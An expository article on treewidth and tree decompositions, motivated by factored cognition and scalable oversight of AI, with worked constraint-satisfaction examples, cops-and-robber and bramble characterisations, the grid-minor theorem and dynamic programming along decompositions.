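# Treewidth and tree decompositions as a measure of how far a problem can be decomposed

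## What it means to split a problem into parts

Treewidth is a number that measures how close a network is to being a tree. Computer scientists use it because many problems that are hard in general become easy when their network of dependencies has small treewidth. It also bears on when many people or programs can together solve a problem that is too large for any one of them, if each sees only a small part of it.

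How well a problem splits depends on how much the person working on one part needs to know about the rest, not on the number of parts. This is close to what the economist Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. A tax office can divide a million returns among a thousand clerks because hardly anything on one return depends on what is on another. A thousand writers would struggle to divide a novel among themselves, because chapter 30 has to agree with what happened in chapter 3.

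### Factored cognition and HCH

The research non-profit Ought calls this kind of divided thinking factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* examines whether difficult problems can be solved through small, mostly context-free contributions from agents who do not know the whole problem. The thought experiment starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. If that person can also hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes of their own and whose answers arrive immediately, they can clearly do more. Each assistant then gets 100 assistants, and so on down. Three levels below the top, the tree holds about a million people and some 29 years of thinking, though no one in it has worked for more than 15 minutes.

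The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano took the idea to its limit in a 2016 post, republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018). In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

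Readers of the post asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh forwards each question unchanged, he creates an endless chain of copies, none of whom does any work. One commenter, Vaniver, described a strategy that avoids this, in which each copy answers what he can and splits only the questions that are too complicated. A copy who wants to prove a conjecture might see that it would follow from lemmas A, B and C, and ask for a proof of each separately. The copy given lemma A does the same, and so on until a copy receives a lemma he can prove directly. Each copy then returns his answer to the copy who asked. Copies in different branches never talk to each other, so they might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times. The subquestions also have to keep getting smaller in some definite sense. Christiano agreed that if they don't, the definition fits many different systems.

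Another commenter asked what a finite version could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thought each. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass along pointers to material they had not read, and added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, so a lack of total effort is hardly the issue. They disagreed about whether physics can be divided into pieces that each take no more than a day.

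How far a problem can be decomposed matters particularly to people who want to supervise AI. Training a system requires some signal of how well it is doing. As *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out, anyone can see who won a game of Go, however strong the players. The results of long-term economic decisions, though, take years to appear, so someone who may be less capable than the system has to judge its decisions in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) calls the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills "scalable oversight". If a hard judgement can be split into parts that a person can check, the supervisor does not need to be as capable as the system.

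Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, tries to build such a supervisor in stages. Developers train a model to imitate a person answering questions. They then give the person fast copies of that model as assistants, train a new model to imitate the person working with them, and repeat. This procedure approximates the ideal, HCH, although an unlimited tree of people could do things that no trained model can, such as playing perfect chess by exploring every line of play. In debate, a related proposal, two AI systems argue about an answer and focus on one disputed step at a time, so the human judge follows a single path down the tree.

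Both proposals depend on what the guide calls the Factored Cognition Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every question can be broken into easier subquestions whose answers settle it, and these can be broken down in turn until a person can answer them unaided. This is a strong claim, because progress may stall if decomposition fails at just one level of difficulty. Even if a good decomposition exists, the person at the top may not be clever enough to find it.

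Developers already build smaller systems similar to HCH. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains language models to delegate subtasks to new instances of themselves, which can delegate in turn, up to a fixed depth. A language model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once. *SearchSwarm* (2026) compares this to the limits of human attention. When the material doesn't fit in one context window, the model can delegate subtasks and receive condensed results. Such a model is a *bounded-context agent*, meaning a person, model or program that can hold only a limited amount of the problem at once. In a *tree of agents*, each agent may pass subproblems to others and sees only their answers.

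Splitting work among AI agents has had mixed results so far. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematics is close to the best case for delegation, since whoever uses a lemma needs its statement and can ignore its proof, but these agents also shared a database, which a strict tree of agents would not have. Business software looks less favourable. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (KIberblick, 2026), a German summary of advice that Anthropic published in October, reports that a single agent that loaded knowledge when it needed it often did better than a team of subagents, and usually cost less. One reason was that every handover between agents is a summary, which loses detail. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent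 systems* (2026) adds that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle to deal with each other as long-lived peers.

This suggests that the interactions between a problem's parts determine how far it can be decomposed. To be more exact, we need a description of the problem that shows which parts depend on which.

### Problems as constraints

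The standard description is the *constraint satisfaction problem*, which consists of a set of variables, a finite set of values for each, and constraints on which combinations of values are allowed. A solution gives every variable a value without violating any constraint. In a Sudoku, the variables are the 81 squares, the values are the digits 1 to 9, and the constraints forbid repeating a digit in a row, a column or a three-by-three box. In map colouring, the variables are the countries, the values are the colours, and the constraints require neighbouring countries to have different colours.

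A *graph* is a set of points, called vertices, together with lines, called edges, that each connect two of them. The *constraint graph* of a problem has one vertex per variable and an edge between any two variables that share a constraint. It does not record what the constraints require. For the map, the constraint graph shows which countries border each other. For the Sudoku, it is denser, with 20 edges at every square and 810 in all.

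A *tree* is a connected graph without cycles, so exactly one route leads from any vertex to any other. An organisation chart in which everybody except the person at the top has one boss is a tree. Trees are convenient for dividing work because removing a vertex from the middle of one splits the rest into separate pieces. If the tree is a constraint graph, then once someone fixes the value of the variable at that vertex, the pieces no longer constrain each other, and different people can solve them independently.

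### What counts as hard

Testing every possible assignment of values to variables solves any constraint satisfaction problem. With $n$ variables and $d$ values for each, there are $d^n$ assignments. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion, which a computer can get through, but a hundred such variables give $10^{100}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Brute-force search of this kind takes *exponential time*, because each additional variable multiplies the work by $d$. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Doubling $n$ multiplies $n^3$ by eight but squares $2^n$. Theorists roughly equate polynomial time with feasibility, although an algorithm that takes $n^{50}$ steps is impractical.

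Many problems have solutions that are quick to check but apparently slow to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates this with Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Constraint satisfaction in general is NP-hard, as is colouring a map with three colours.

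A small change in the rules can turn a problem with a known polynomial-time algorithm into one without. In 3-SAT, every variable is true or false, and each constraint is a clause, a list of at most three conditions such as "x is true" or "y is false", of which at least one must hold. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that the version with at most two conditions per clause has a polynomial-time algorithm, while nobody knows one for 3-SAT. For years many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables and is stronger than the claim that it has no polynomial-time algorithm. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Their algorithms still take more than polynomial time, so NP-hard problems remain hard as far as anyone knows, though nobody has proved that they must be.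 The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they are hard at 96%.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases in a whole class of problems, so it doesn't determine whether one particular timetabling problem is hard. Theorists therefore look for a feature of the input, called a *parameter* $k$, that could account for the difficulty. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k)$ times a polynomial in the input size, where $f$ may grow very fast but depends only on $k$.

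Suppose a museum wants to post $k$ guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one end or both. This is the vertex cover problem, and it is NP-hard. Testing every group of $k$ junctions out of $n$ takes on the order of $n^k$ steps. A better method picks any corridor that has no guard yet. One of its two ends must get a guard, so the method tries both possibilities and repeats this with the corridors that remain. Every choice uses up a guard, so the search ends after at most $k$ rounds, with at most $2^k$ branches. The work in each branch grows only modestly with the size of the museum, so the method is practical even for a huge museum if it needs few guards. With 10 guards and 10,000 junctions, there are at most 1,024 branches, compared with about $3 \times 10^{33}$ groups to test by the first method.

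Other problems are hard to split this way. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Such a group is called a clique, and no known algorithm finds one significantly faster than trying all groups of 300.

### Two problems of the same size

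Suppose a chain of 100 constraints, each between two neighbouring variables, links 101 variables. If each variable has ten possible values, there are $10^{101}$ assignments. A different worker handles each constraint. The first lists the values of variable 2 that are compatible with at least one value of variable 1. This list has at most ten entries. The second worker lists the values of variable 3 that are compatible with at least one value on the first list, and the others continue in the same way. If any list is empty, the problem has no solution. Otherwise, the workers can find a solution by choosing a value from the last list and going back along the chain, picking a compatible value at each step.

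Each worker tests at most 100 pairs of values, so the whole job takes at most 10,000 tests. Each worker sees at most two variables, one constraint and a short list. A chain of a million constraints would need more workers, but each worker's task would be no larger.

Suppose a committee needs one member from each of 100 departments. Each department puts forward ten candidates, and any two members must be willing to work together. This problem has 100 variables with ten values each, so it has slightly fewer possible assignments than the chain. But there is a constraint between every pair of variables, which makes 4,950 constraints in total. Choosing the committee is again a search for a clique, this time among candidates instead of Facebook users.

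Suppose two workers split it down the middle. The first can draw up acceptable half-committees for departments 1 to 50, but whether one of these fits with the other half depends on all 50 of its members, so a list of ten entries can't summarize them. In the worst case, the first worker must pass on about $10^{50}$ half-committees. Cutting in a different place or hiring more workers doesn't help much, because the choice in each department on one side of a cut affects the choices in every department on the other. Many committees are still easy to fill (if everybody gets along, any choice will do). The failure of this way of splitting doesn't rule out a cleverer method, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for all such committees.

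The chain, like every other tree with at least one edge, has treewidth 1. The committee's graph, which has 100 vertices and an edge between every pair, has treewidth 99, the highest possible for 100 vertices. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026), a paper about which inputs a decision can safely ignore, states the usual bound for constraint problems of treewidth $w$. The bound applies to dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once, stores the results and combines them. Given a suitable division of the graph, this takes about $N \cdot b^{w+1}$ steps, where $N$ is the size of the problem and $b$ is the largest number of values any variable can take. With $N = 100$ constraints and $b = 10$, the chain takes about $100 \times 10^2$ steps, the same 10,000 tests as before. For the committee, the factor $b^{w+1}$ is $10^{100}$, which is no better than brute force.

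So for problems stated as variables and constraints, small treewidth is enough to let many workers who each see only a small part solve the whole. It is much less obvious that small treewidth is necessary, or that it is the formal condition under which the division of labour Ought and Christiano had in mind would work. Their agents exchange questions and answers in ordinary language, can choose how to split a problem, and can ask for help repeatedly.

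## Tree decompositions and treewidth

The bound of $N \cdot b^{w+1}$ steps for dynamic programming only applies once somebody has divided the constraint graph suitably. The division it needs is a *tree decomposition*, which covers the graph with overlapping groups of vertices, called *bags*, and arranges the bags in a tree. Three conditions must hold:

1. Every vertex is in at least one bag.
2. For every edge, at least one bag contains both ends.
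3. The bags that contain a given vertex form a connected part of the tree.

The condition on edges ensures that every constraint between two variables can be checked within a single bag. The condition on connectedness ensures that if a variable appears in two bags, it also appears in every bag between them. Otherwise, a solver could give the variable different values in two distant bags, and comparing neighboring bags would not reveal the conflict.

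The *width* of a decomposition is the number of vertices in its largest bag minus one. A graph's *treewidth*, written $w$, is the smallest width of any of its tree decompositions. A single bag containing all $n$ vertices is a valid decomposition, so treewidth is at most $n-1$. As Harvey and Wood (2013) explain in *Parameters Tied to Treewidth*, the definition subtracts one only so that trees have treewidth 1.

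### A small example

Take a problem with seven variables, A to G, and nine constraints, between the pairs AB, AC, BC, BD, CD, DE, DF, EF and FG. The constraint graph consists of two triangles that share the side BC, a third triangle attached at D, and G hanging off F. Four bags in a row cover it:

{A, B, C} — {B, C, D} — {D, E, F} — {F, G}

Every edge lies inside a bag, and the variables that appear in two bags (B, C, D and F) appear in neighbouring ones. The largest bag has three vertices, so the width is 2. No decomposition of this graph has a smaller width, because the three vertices of a triangle always share a bag, as explained below. The treewidth is therefore 2.

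The vertices that two neighbouring bags share form a *separator*. Here the separators are {B, C}, {D} and {F}. Removing D disconnects A, B and C from E, F and G, so once D has a value, the two sides no longer constrain each other.

In every tree decomposition, the vertices shared by two neighbouring bags X and Y form a separator between the parts of the graph on either side. To see why, suppose we cut the tree between X and Y. The bags containing any given vertex are connected in the tree, so a vertex that appears on both sides of the cut must be in both X and Y. Every other vertex appears on one side only. No edge joins a vertex that appears only on the left to one that appears only on the right, because some bag would have to contain both. Every path from one side to the other must therefore pass through the separator.

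Suppose someone adds a tenth constraint, between A and G. Simplifying the graph helps show the effect. *Contracting* an edge merges its two ends into one vertex, which keeps the neighbours of both. A *minor* of a graph is any graph obtained from it by contracting edges and deleting edges or vertices. None of these operations can raise the treewidth. After a contraction, for instance, the old decomposition still works if the merged vertex replaces the two old ones in every bag.

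Merging D, E, F and G gives a single vertex that is a neighbour of B and C through D, and of A through G. Together with the triangle ABC, this vertex forms $K_4$, the graph with four vertices and an edge between every pair, which has treewidth 3. The ten-edge graph therefore has treewidth at least 3. Its treewidth is exactly 3, because putting A into every bag gives a valid decomposition whose largest bags have four vertices. Any new edge can be handled the same way, by putting one of its endpoints into every bag, so one extra constraint never raises treewidth by more than one.

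The constraint AG increases the width because A must be in every bag along the chain. A constraint between E and G would leave the width unchanged, because the last bag could become {E, F, G}.

### Treewidth and the number of edges

For a tree, bags that each hold a vertex and its parent give width 1. A cycle has treewidth 2, achieved by bags that each hold one fixed vertex and two consecutive vertices of the rest of the cycle. An $n$-by-$n$ grid has treewidth $n$. If its vertices are numbered row by row, bags of $n+1$ consecutive vertices contain every horizontal and vertical edge. It is harder to show that no smaller width is possible for grids, and the proof comes below.

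A complete graph on $n$ vertices, with an edge between every pair, has treewidth $n-1$, so no decomposition improves on a single bag containing every vertex. In any tree decomposition, the bags that contain a given vertex form a subtree. Any two of these subtrees overlap, because any two vertices share a bag. Subtrees of a tree that overlap in pairs all have a node in common, so some bag contains every vertex. By the same argument, any clique inside a larger graph lies in a single bag, including the triangles of the example and the nine squares of a Sudoku row. The variables of a constraint form a clique, so even a constraint on many variables can be checked within one bag.

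*Strongly sublinear separators and polynomial expansion* (2015) defines an *$\alpha$-expander* as a graph in which every set of $s$ vertices, up to half of the total, has at least $\alpha s$ neighbours outside the set. Kolesnik and Wormald proved that, for every sufficiently large even number of vertices, there is a $1/7$-expander with three edges at each vertex.

These expanders have treewidth proportional to $n$. By a lemma that Perarnau and Serra (2011) use in *On the tree-depth of Random Graphs*, a graph of treewidth $w$ has a set of $w+1$ vertices whose removal splits the rest into two sides with no edges between them, each containing at least a third of the remaining vertices. The smaller side therefore has at least $(n-w-1)/3$ vertices. In an expander, it must have at least $(n-w-1)/21$ neighbours outside itself, all of them among the $w+1$ removed vertices. Hence $w+1 \geq (n-w-1)/21$,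 so $w+1 \geq n/22$. For an upper bound, Gaspers (2026) proved in *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* that no graph in which each vertex has at most three edges has treewidth much above $0.14n$.

| Graph with a million vertices | Edges | Treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 999,999 | 1 |
| Cycle | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Grid, 1,000 by 1,000 | 1,998,000 | 1,000 |
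| 1/7-expander, three edges per vertex | 1,500,000 | roughly 45,000 to 140,000 |
| Complete graph | about 500 billion | 999,999 |

A graph of treewidth $w$ has at most $wn$ edges, so having many edges forces large treewidth. A graph with few edges can also have large treewidth. The expander has fewer edges than the grid but at least 45 times its treewidth, because the two graphs' edges are arranged differently. The grid's edges connect only near neighbours, so removing a line of 1,000 vertices cuts it in half, whereas no small set of vertices does the same to the expander.

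Random graphs can have large treewidth even with few edges. Perarnau and Serra connect each pair of vertices with probability $c/n$, so that a vertex has about $c$ edges on average. If $c$ is below 1, the graph almost certainly consists of small pieces with at most one cycle each, and its treewidth is at most 2. For any fixed $c$ above 1, treewidth grows in proportion to $n$. With $c = 1.1$, a graph with a million vertices has about 550,000 edges, little more than half as many as a tree of that size.

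A graph of large treewidth can still have some sparse cuts. If a single edge joins two large expanders, removing that edge separates them, but neither expander has a sparse cut of its own. *On the expansion of Hanoi graphs* (2025) explains that large expansion rules out sparse cuts, while large treewidth rules out decomposing the graph *recursively* by sparse cuts. An easy first split is therefore only weak evidence for the Factored Cognition Hypothesis.

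### Removing variables one at a time

Treewidth has several equivalent definitions, one of which doesn't use a tree. In this definition, we remove a graph's vertices one at a time, and before removing each, we add an edge between any two of its remaining neighbours that aren't already joined. The width of a removal order is the largest number of remaining neighbours that any vertex has when we remove it, and treewidth is the smallest width of any order. In a constraint problem, removing a variable means replacing all its constraints with a single new constraint on its neighbours, which is why we add edges between them.

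In the example, removing the vertices in alphabetical order works well, because each vertex has at most two remaining neighbours when it is removed and no edges are added. A has B and C, B then has C and D, C has only D, D has E and F, and so on. Starting with D is a mistake because it has four neighbours, and removing it adds the edges BE, BF, CE and CF.

An order gives a tree decomposition in which each bag consists of a vertex and the neighbours it has when it is removed. The reverse conversion starts by dropping any bag that lies entirely inside a neighbouring one. A bag at the end of a branch then contains a vertex that appears in no other bag. All its neighbours are in that bag, so it has at most $w$ of them. Removing that vertex and repeating these steps gives the order.

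The original edges and the added ones together always form a *chordal* graph, in which every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, an edge between two vertices that are not consecutive on the cycle. Treewidth is also the smallest value, over all chordal graphs containing the original, of the largest clique's size minus one. The nine-edge example is already chordal, but adding AG creates the cycle A–G–F–D–B, which has no chord. Adding AF and AD makes the graph chordal again, but AD turns A, B, C and D into a clique of four, which again gives treewidth 3.

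### Cops, a robber and brambles

Treewidth can be defined equivalently by a game. A robber stands on a vertex and can run along edges as fast as he likes, but not through a vertex that a cop occupies. The cops fly by helicopter and can land on any vertex. The course notes *Tree-Decompositions of Graphs* describe the version that matches treewidth, in which the cops always see the robber, but he sees each helicopter approaching and can run before it lands. Seymour and Thomas proved in *Graph Searching and a Min-Max Theorem for Tree-Width* (1993) that on a graph of treewidth $w$, the smallest number of cops that can always catch him is $w+1$.

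Three cops win on the nine-edge example by following the bags. They land on B, C and D. If the robber is at A, the cop on D flies there, and the robber is trapped because the other two still hold B and C. If he is among E, F and G, the cop on D stays put while the other two fly to E and F. He can only flee to G, and the cop on E follows him there. At each step, the cops who stay put hold the separator, so the robber can't return to vertices they have already searched.

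The number of cops needed depends heavily on the robber's speed. *Flip-width* (Toruńczyk, 2023) studies robbers who can run only a limited distance each turn. If the robber can move along only one edge per turn, the number of cops needed is determined by how sparse the graph is. Four are enough on any graph where every vertex has three edges, including the expander with a million vertices, where catching the fast robber takes more than 45,000.

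The robber's side of the game leads to lower bounds. A *bramble* is a collection of connected parts of the graph, any two of which touch, meaning that they share a vertex or have an edge between them. Its *order* is the size of the smallest set of vertices that includes at least one from every part. If there are fewer cops than the order, some part is always free of cops, and the robber stays in it. When cops are about to land in that part, another part will be free after they land. The two parts touch, and neither contains a cop who is staying put, so the robber can reach the other part before the cops land.

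A bramble of order $k$ therefore proves that the treewidth is at least $k-1$. In the example with AG, the parts {A}, {B}, {C} and {D, E, F, G} all touch, and since they don't overlap, hitting them all takes four vertices. Harvey and Wood give a bramble for the $n$-by-$n$ grid. One part is the bottom row, and another is the right-hand column without its bottom corner. The others are all the crosses formed by one full row and one full column of the remaining $(n-1)$-by-$(n-1)$ grid. Hitting every cross takes at least $n-1$ vertices, because fewer would miss some row and some column of the smaller grid, and hence the cross they form. Hitting the bottom row and the right-hand column takes two more, so the order is $n+1$ and the treewidth is at least $n$.

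Seymour and Thomas also proved the harder converse, that every graph of treewidth $w$ has a bramble of order $w+1$. So a decomposition can prove that treewidth is small and a bramble can prove that it is large, but the bramble may be too big to write down. *Constant Congestion Brambles* (2020) reports that in expanders with a fixed number of edges per vertex, brambles of order well above $\sqrt{n}$ have exponentially many parts.

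### The grid-minor theorem

Since the $g$-by-$g$ grid has treewidth $g$, any graph with that grid as a minor has treewidth at least $g$. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved a converse, the *grid-minor theorem*. For every $g$ there is a number $f(g)$ such that every graph of treewidth at least $f(g)$ has a $g$-by-$g$ grid as a minor. So a constraint graph that cannot be decomposed into small parts has a large grid of dependencies as a minor.

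How large $f(g)$ must be is still open. The early bounds were exponential or worse. Chekuri and Chuzhoy proved the first polynomial bound, $g^{98}$ times logarithmic factors, and by 2019 Chuzhoy and Tan had lowered the exponent to 9 in *Towards Tight(er) Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem*. The best bound so far is $g^6$ times logarithmic factors, which Hajiaghayi proved in November 2026 in *A Polynomial-Time Sixth-Power Excluded Grid Theorem*, along with a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that finds the grid. Robertson, Seymour and Robin Thomas had shown that at least $g^2 \log g$ is necessary and suggested that this might also be sufficient, while Demaine and Hajiaghayi conjectured $g^3$.

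Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a treewidth of a million guarantees only a 10-by-10 grid. The guarantee is much stronger for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. *An improved bound on the treewidth of planar graphs excluding a grid* (2026) shows that a planar graph without a $t$-by-$t$ grid minor has treewidth at most $4t+4$, so a treewidth of a million guarantees a grid with nearly 250,000 vertices on each side. Directed graphs have their own versions of treewidth and grids. Campos, Ibiapina and colleagues gave the first polynomial bound for them, also in November 2026, in *Toward a human-friendly proof of a polynomial bound for the Directed Grid*. The polynomial has degree 20,031,568.

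Algorithm designers use the theorem to show that treewidth is small. Suppose 200 guards are enough for the museum that needs a guard on every corridor, and no corridors cross. A 21-by-21 grid needs at least 220 guards, and a minor never needs more guards than the original graph, so the museum can't have that grid as a minor. Its treewidth is then at most 88, however large the museum is.

### Pathwidth and treedepth

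*Pathwidth* has the same definition as treewidth, except that the bags must form a path instead of any tree. It is never smaller than treewidth, and exceeds it by at most a logarithmic factor. The example's bags form a path, so its pathwidth is also 2. A complete binary tree, in which every vertex above the bottom level has two children, has treewidth 1, but its pathwidth is about half its height. In the pursuit game, the number of cops needed to catch a robber they can't see is the pathwidth plus one.

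*Treedepth* measures how deep a recursive division of a graph has to go. Each round removes one vertex from every remaining connected piece, and the treedepth is the smallest number of rounds needed to remove every vertex. The nine-edge example has treedepth 4. Removing D leaves the triangle ABC, which takes three more rounds, and the path E–F–G, which takes two. For a path, removing the middle vertex of each piece takes the fewest rounds, so 15 vertices take four rounds and a million take 20.

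Perarnau and Serra relate treedepth $td$ to treewidth $w$ by $w \leq td \leq w(\log_2 n + 1)$ for a graph with $n$ vertices. Treedepth can therefore grow without limit while treewidth stays at 1, but at most logarithmically in $n$. The difference matters for a worker who has to remember every choice made higher up in the recursion, since there may be as many choices as rounds.

### Origins

Several groups arrived at treewidth independently. Umberto Bertelè and Francesco Brioschi came first, with their 1972 book *Nonserial Dynamic Programming*, on optimizing a function by eliminating its variables one at a time. They called the difficulty of the best elimination order the "dimension" of the problem. Bodlaender's survey *A partial k-arboretum of graphs with bounded treewidth* (1998) explains how this dimension is equivalent to treewidth.

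Rudolf Halin rediscovered treewidth in 1976 while working in pure graph theory. In his version, treewidth plus one is the smallest number of colours with which some chordal graph containing the original can be coloured so that adjacent vertices differ. Robertson and Seymour rediscovered it in the 1980s, in the series of papers proving that every family of graphs closed under taking minors is characterised by a finite list of forbidden minors. The proof treats families of bounded treewidth separately, because they are easier, and uses the grid-minor theorem for the others.

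Stefan Arnborg and Andrzej Proskurowski, who worked on algorithms, studied *partial k-trees*, another name for the graphs of treewidth at most $k$. A *k-tree* is a graph built from a clique of $k+1$ vertices by repeatedly adding a vertex with edges to $k$ existing ones that are all neighbours of each other. Deleting edges or vertices from a k-tree gives a partial k-tree. With Derek Corneil, they proved in 1987 that computing treewidth is NP-hard. Two years later, Arnborg and Proskurowski showed that many NP-hard problems have linear-time algorithms on partial k-trees when $k$ is fixed.

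## Solving constraint and graph problems along a tree decomposition

A solver can work through a tree decomposition one bag at a time, passing a table from each bag to the next. The workers on the chain of 100 constraints did the same, except that their lists described one variable and these tables can describe several.

The solver first picks any bag as the *root*. Every other bag then has a *parent*, the next bag on the way to the root, and the bags without children are the *leaves*. The steps are:

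1. At each leaf, list all assignments of values to the bag's variables and delete those that violate a constraint inside the bag.
2. Project the remaining rows onto the separator between the leaf and its parent. This means noting, for each assignment of the separator, whether any remaining row agrees with it. The resulting table is the *message* to the parent.
3. At the parent, list the assignments of that bag. Delete those that violate a constraint, and those that disagree with a child's message. This matching of tables is a *join*.
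4. Continue up the tree. The problem has a solution exactly when at least one row remains at the root.

To find a solution, the solver works back down the tree from the root to the leaves. It picks a remaining row at the root, then at each child a row that agrees with the parent's row on the separator. A matching row always exists, because otherwise the join would have deleted the parent's row, so the solver never has to undo a choice.

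The projection discards a lot of detail, but none that is needed at the parent. In the seven-variable example, B and C separate A from the variables D to G, so the computation at the parent depends on whether some value of A fits the values of B and C, but not on which value it is.

### A worked colouring

Suppose there are three colours and the nine constraints of that example require neighbours to have different colours. Brute force would test $3^7 = 2{,}187$ assignments. The four bags, {A, B, C}, {B, C, D}, {D, E, F} and {F, G}, have at most 27 + 27 + 27 + 9 = 90 rows in total.

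With {B, C, D} as the root, {A, B, C} and {F, G} are leaves. If each message entry holds the number of ways to colour the variables beyond the separator, instead of a yes or no, the same steps count the solutions.

At {A, B, C}, the three colours all differ in only six of the 27 rows, so only those six remain. Each gives a different pair of colours to B and C. At {F, G}, six of nine rows remain, two for each colour of F. At {D, E, F}, six of 27 rows remain, and the message about F doubles the count for each. Each colour of D appears in two of these rows, which gives four ways for each colour of D.

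| Message from | Assignment of the separator | Ways to colour the variables beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | B and C the same colour (3 cases) | 0 |
| {A, B, C} | B and C different colours (6 cases) | 1 |
| {F, G} | F red, green or blue | 2 for each |
| {D, E, F} | D red, green or blue | 4 for each |

At the root, six rows satisfy the constraints between B, C and D. Each extends in 1 × 4 ways, so there are 24 solutions.

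The entries for the three colours are equal only because nothing in the problem distinguishes the colours. If G must be red, the message about F becomes 0 for red and 1 each for green and blue. The message about D is then 2 for red and 1 each for the others, and the total at the root is eight solutions. With only two colours, no row remains at {A, B, C}, so the solver can stop there.

### What it costs

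If we remove every bag contained in a neighbouring bag, the decomposition has at most $n$ bags. Each bag has at most $w+1$ variables, so it has at most $d^{w+1}$ rows, where $d$ is the number of values per variable. Solving the problem takes about $n \cdot d^{w+1}$ steps. Freuder's *Complexity of K-Tree Structured Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (1990) proves this bound for k-trees, and for partial k-trees when a k-tree containing them is known. The paper treats $k$ as fixed. If $k$ can grow, the bound becomes $n(2d)^{k+1}$, because each row may need to be checked against up to $2^k$ constraints.

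With three colours and 1,000 variables, there are at most 177 million rows at treewidth 10 and about $10^{13}$ at treewidth 20. Doubling the number of variables doubles the work, while adding one to the treewidth triples it.

Freuder illustrates the difference with a variant of the eight queens puzzle, which asks for eight queens on a chessboard with no two attacking each other. Each row of the board has a variable whose value is the column of that row's queen. In the usual puzzle every two rows constrain each other, so the constraint graph is complete and a single bag has to hold all eight variables. Freuder's variant forbids attacks only between queens at most $m$ rows apart. For $m = 2$, six bags of three consecutive rows suffice. Their tables have 3,072 entries in total, compared with about 16.8 million assignments for brute force.

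A separator of $s$ variables has $d^s$ assignments, so the message has at most $d^s$ entries, regardless of the size of the bag. The solver doesn't need to store the bag's whole table. It can generate the rows one by one, use each to update the matching entry of the message, and then discard the row. *Topological Parameters for Time-Space Tradeoff* (2013) states that the time is exponential in the treewidth, but the memory is exponential only in the size of the largest separator. For example, a bag of 20 yes-or-no variables with a separator of three has about a million rows, but its message has eight entries. A bounded-context agent with plenty of time but little memory could still handle that bag.

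*Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for some types of constraint, a smaller number can replace $d$ as the base of the exponential. For instance, two values that play exactly the same role in every constraint can count as one.

### Tree clustering and the extra constraint

In 1988 Dechter and Pearl described *tree clustering*, a full procedure for solving constraint problems that includes building the bags. The solver numbers the variables, always choosing next one with the most neighbours already numbered. It then removes them in reverse order, adding edges that make the graph chordal. The maximal cliques of the chordal graph become the bags, and each bag is attached to an earlier bag with which it shares the most variables. Building this tree of bags takes at most about $n^2$ steps for $n$ variables.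 Most of the computation goes into solving the subproblem in each bag.

When the running example includes its tenth constraint, between A and G, one possible numbering is A, B, C, D, F, E, G. Removing the variables in reverse adds the edges AF and AD, the same two that made this graph chordal before. The bags are {A, B, C, D}, {A, D, F}, {D, E, F} and {A, F, G}, with {A, D, F} joined to each of the other three. They have at most 81 + 27 + 27 + 27 = 162 rows in total, up from 90, and every message now covers two variables.

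| Message from | Variables in the separator | Ways if they have the same colour | Ways if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, F, G} | A and F | 2 | 1 |
| {D, E, F} | D and F | 0 | 1 |
| {A, D, F} | A and D | 2 | 3 |

At the root, {A, B, C, D}, six rows remain. A and D have the same colour in all of them, because B and C take the other two. Each row therefore extends in two ways, which gives 12 solutions. The new constraint halves the number of solutions, but solving the problem this way takes more work. Some of that extra work is useless, because the solver computes six entries at {A, D, F} for pairs in which A and D differ, then discards them all at the root. It couldn't have skipped them, since the constraints that force A and D to match are in a part of the problem it hadn't processed yet.

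Dechter and Pearl built on a 1982 result of Freuder's about *backtracking*, a search that assigns variables in a fixed order and undoes choices when it hits a dead end. Freuder defined the *width* of an order as the largest number of earlier neighbours that any variable has. If the width is $k$ and every permitted assignment of $k$ or fewer variables extends to any further variable, the search never hits a dead end, because at most $k$ earlier choices constrain each new variable.

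A solver can make this condition hold by deleting combinations of values that don't extend. This works well in a tree because suitable orders have width 1, so the solver only has to delete single values, and the graph stays a tree. In other graphs, deleting a combination of values means adding a constraint on several variables, which may increase the width. If the vertices of a large grid are numbered row by row, each has at most two earlier neighbours, one to the left and one above. That order has width 2 however large the grid is, but the grid's treewidth is greater than 2.

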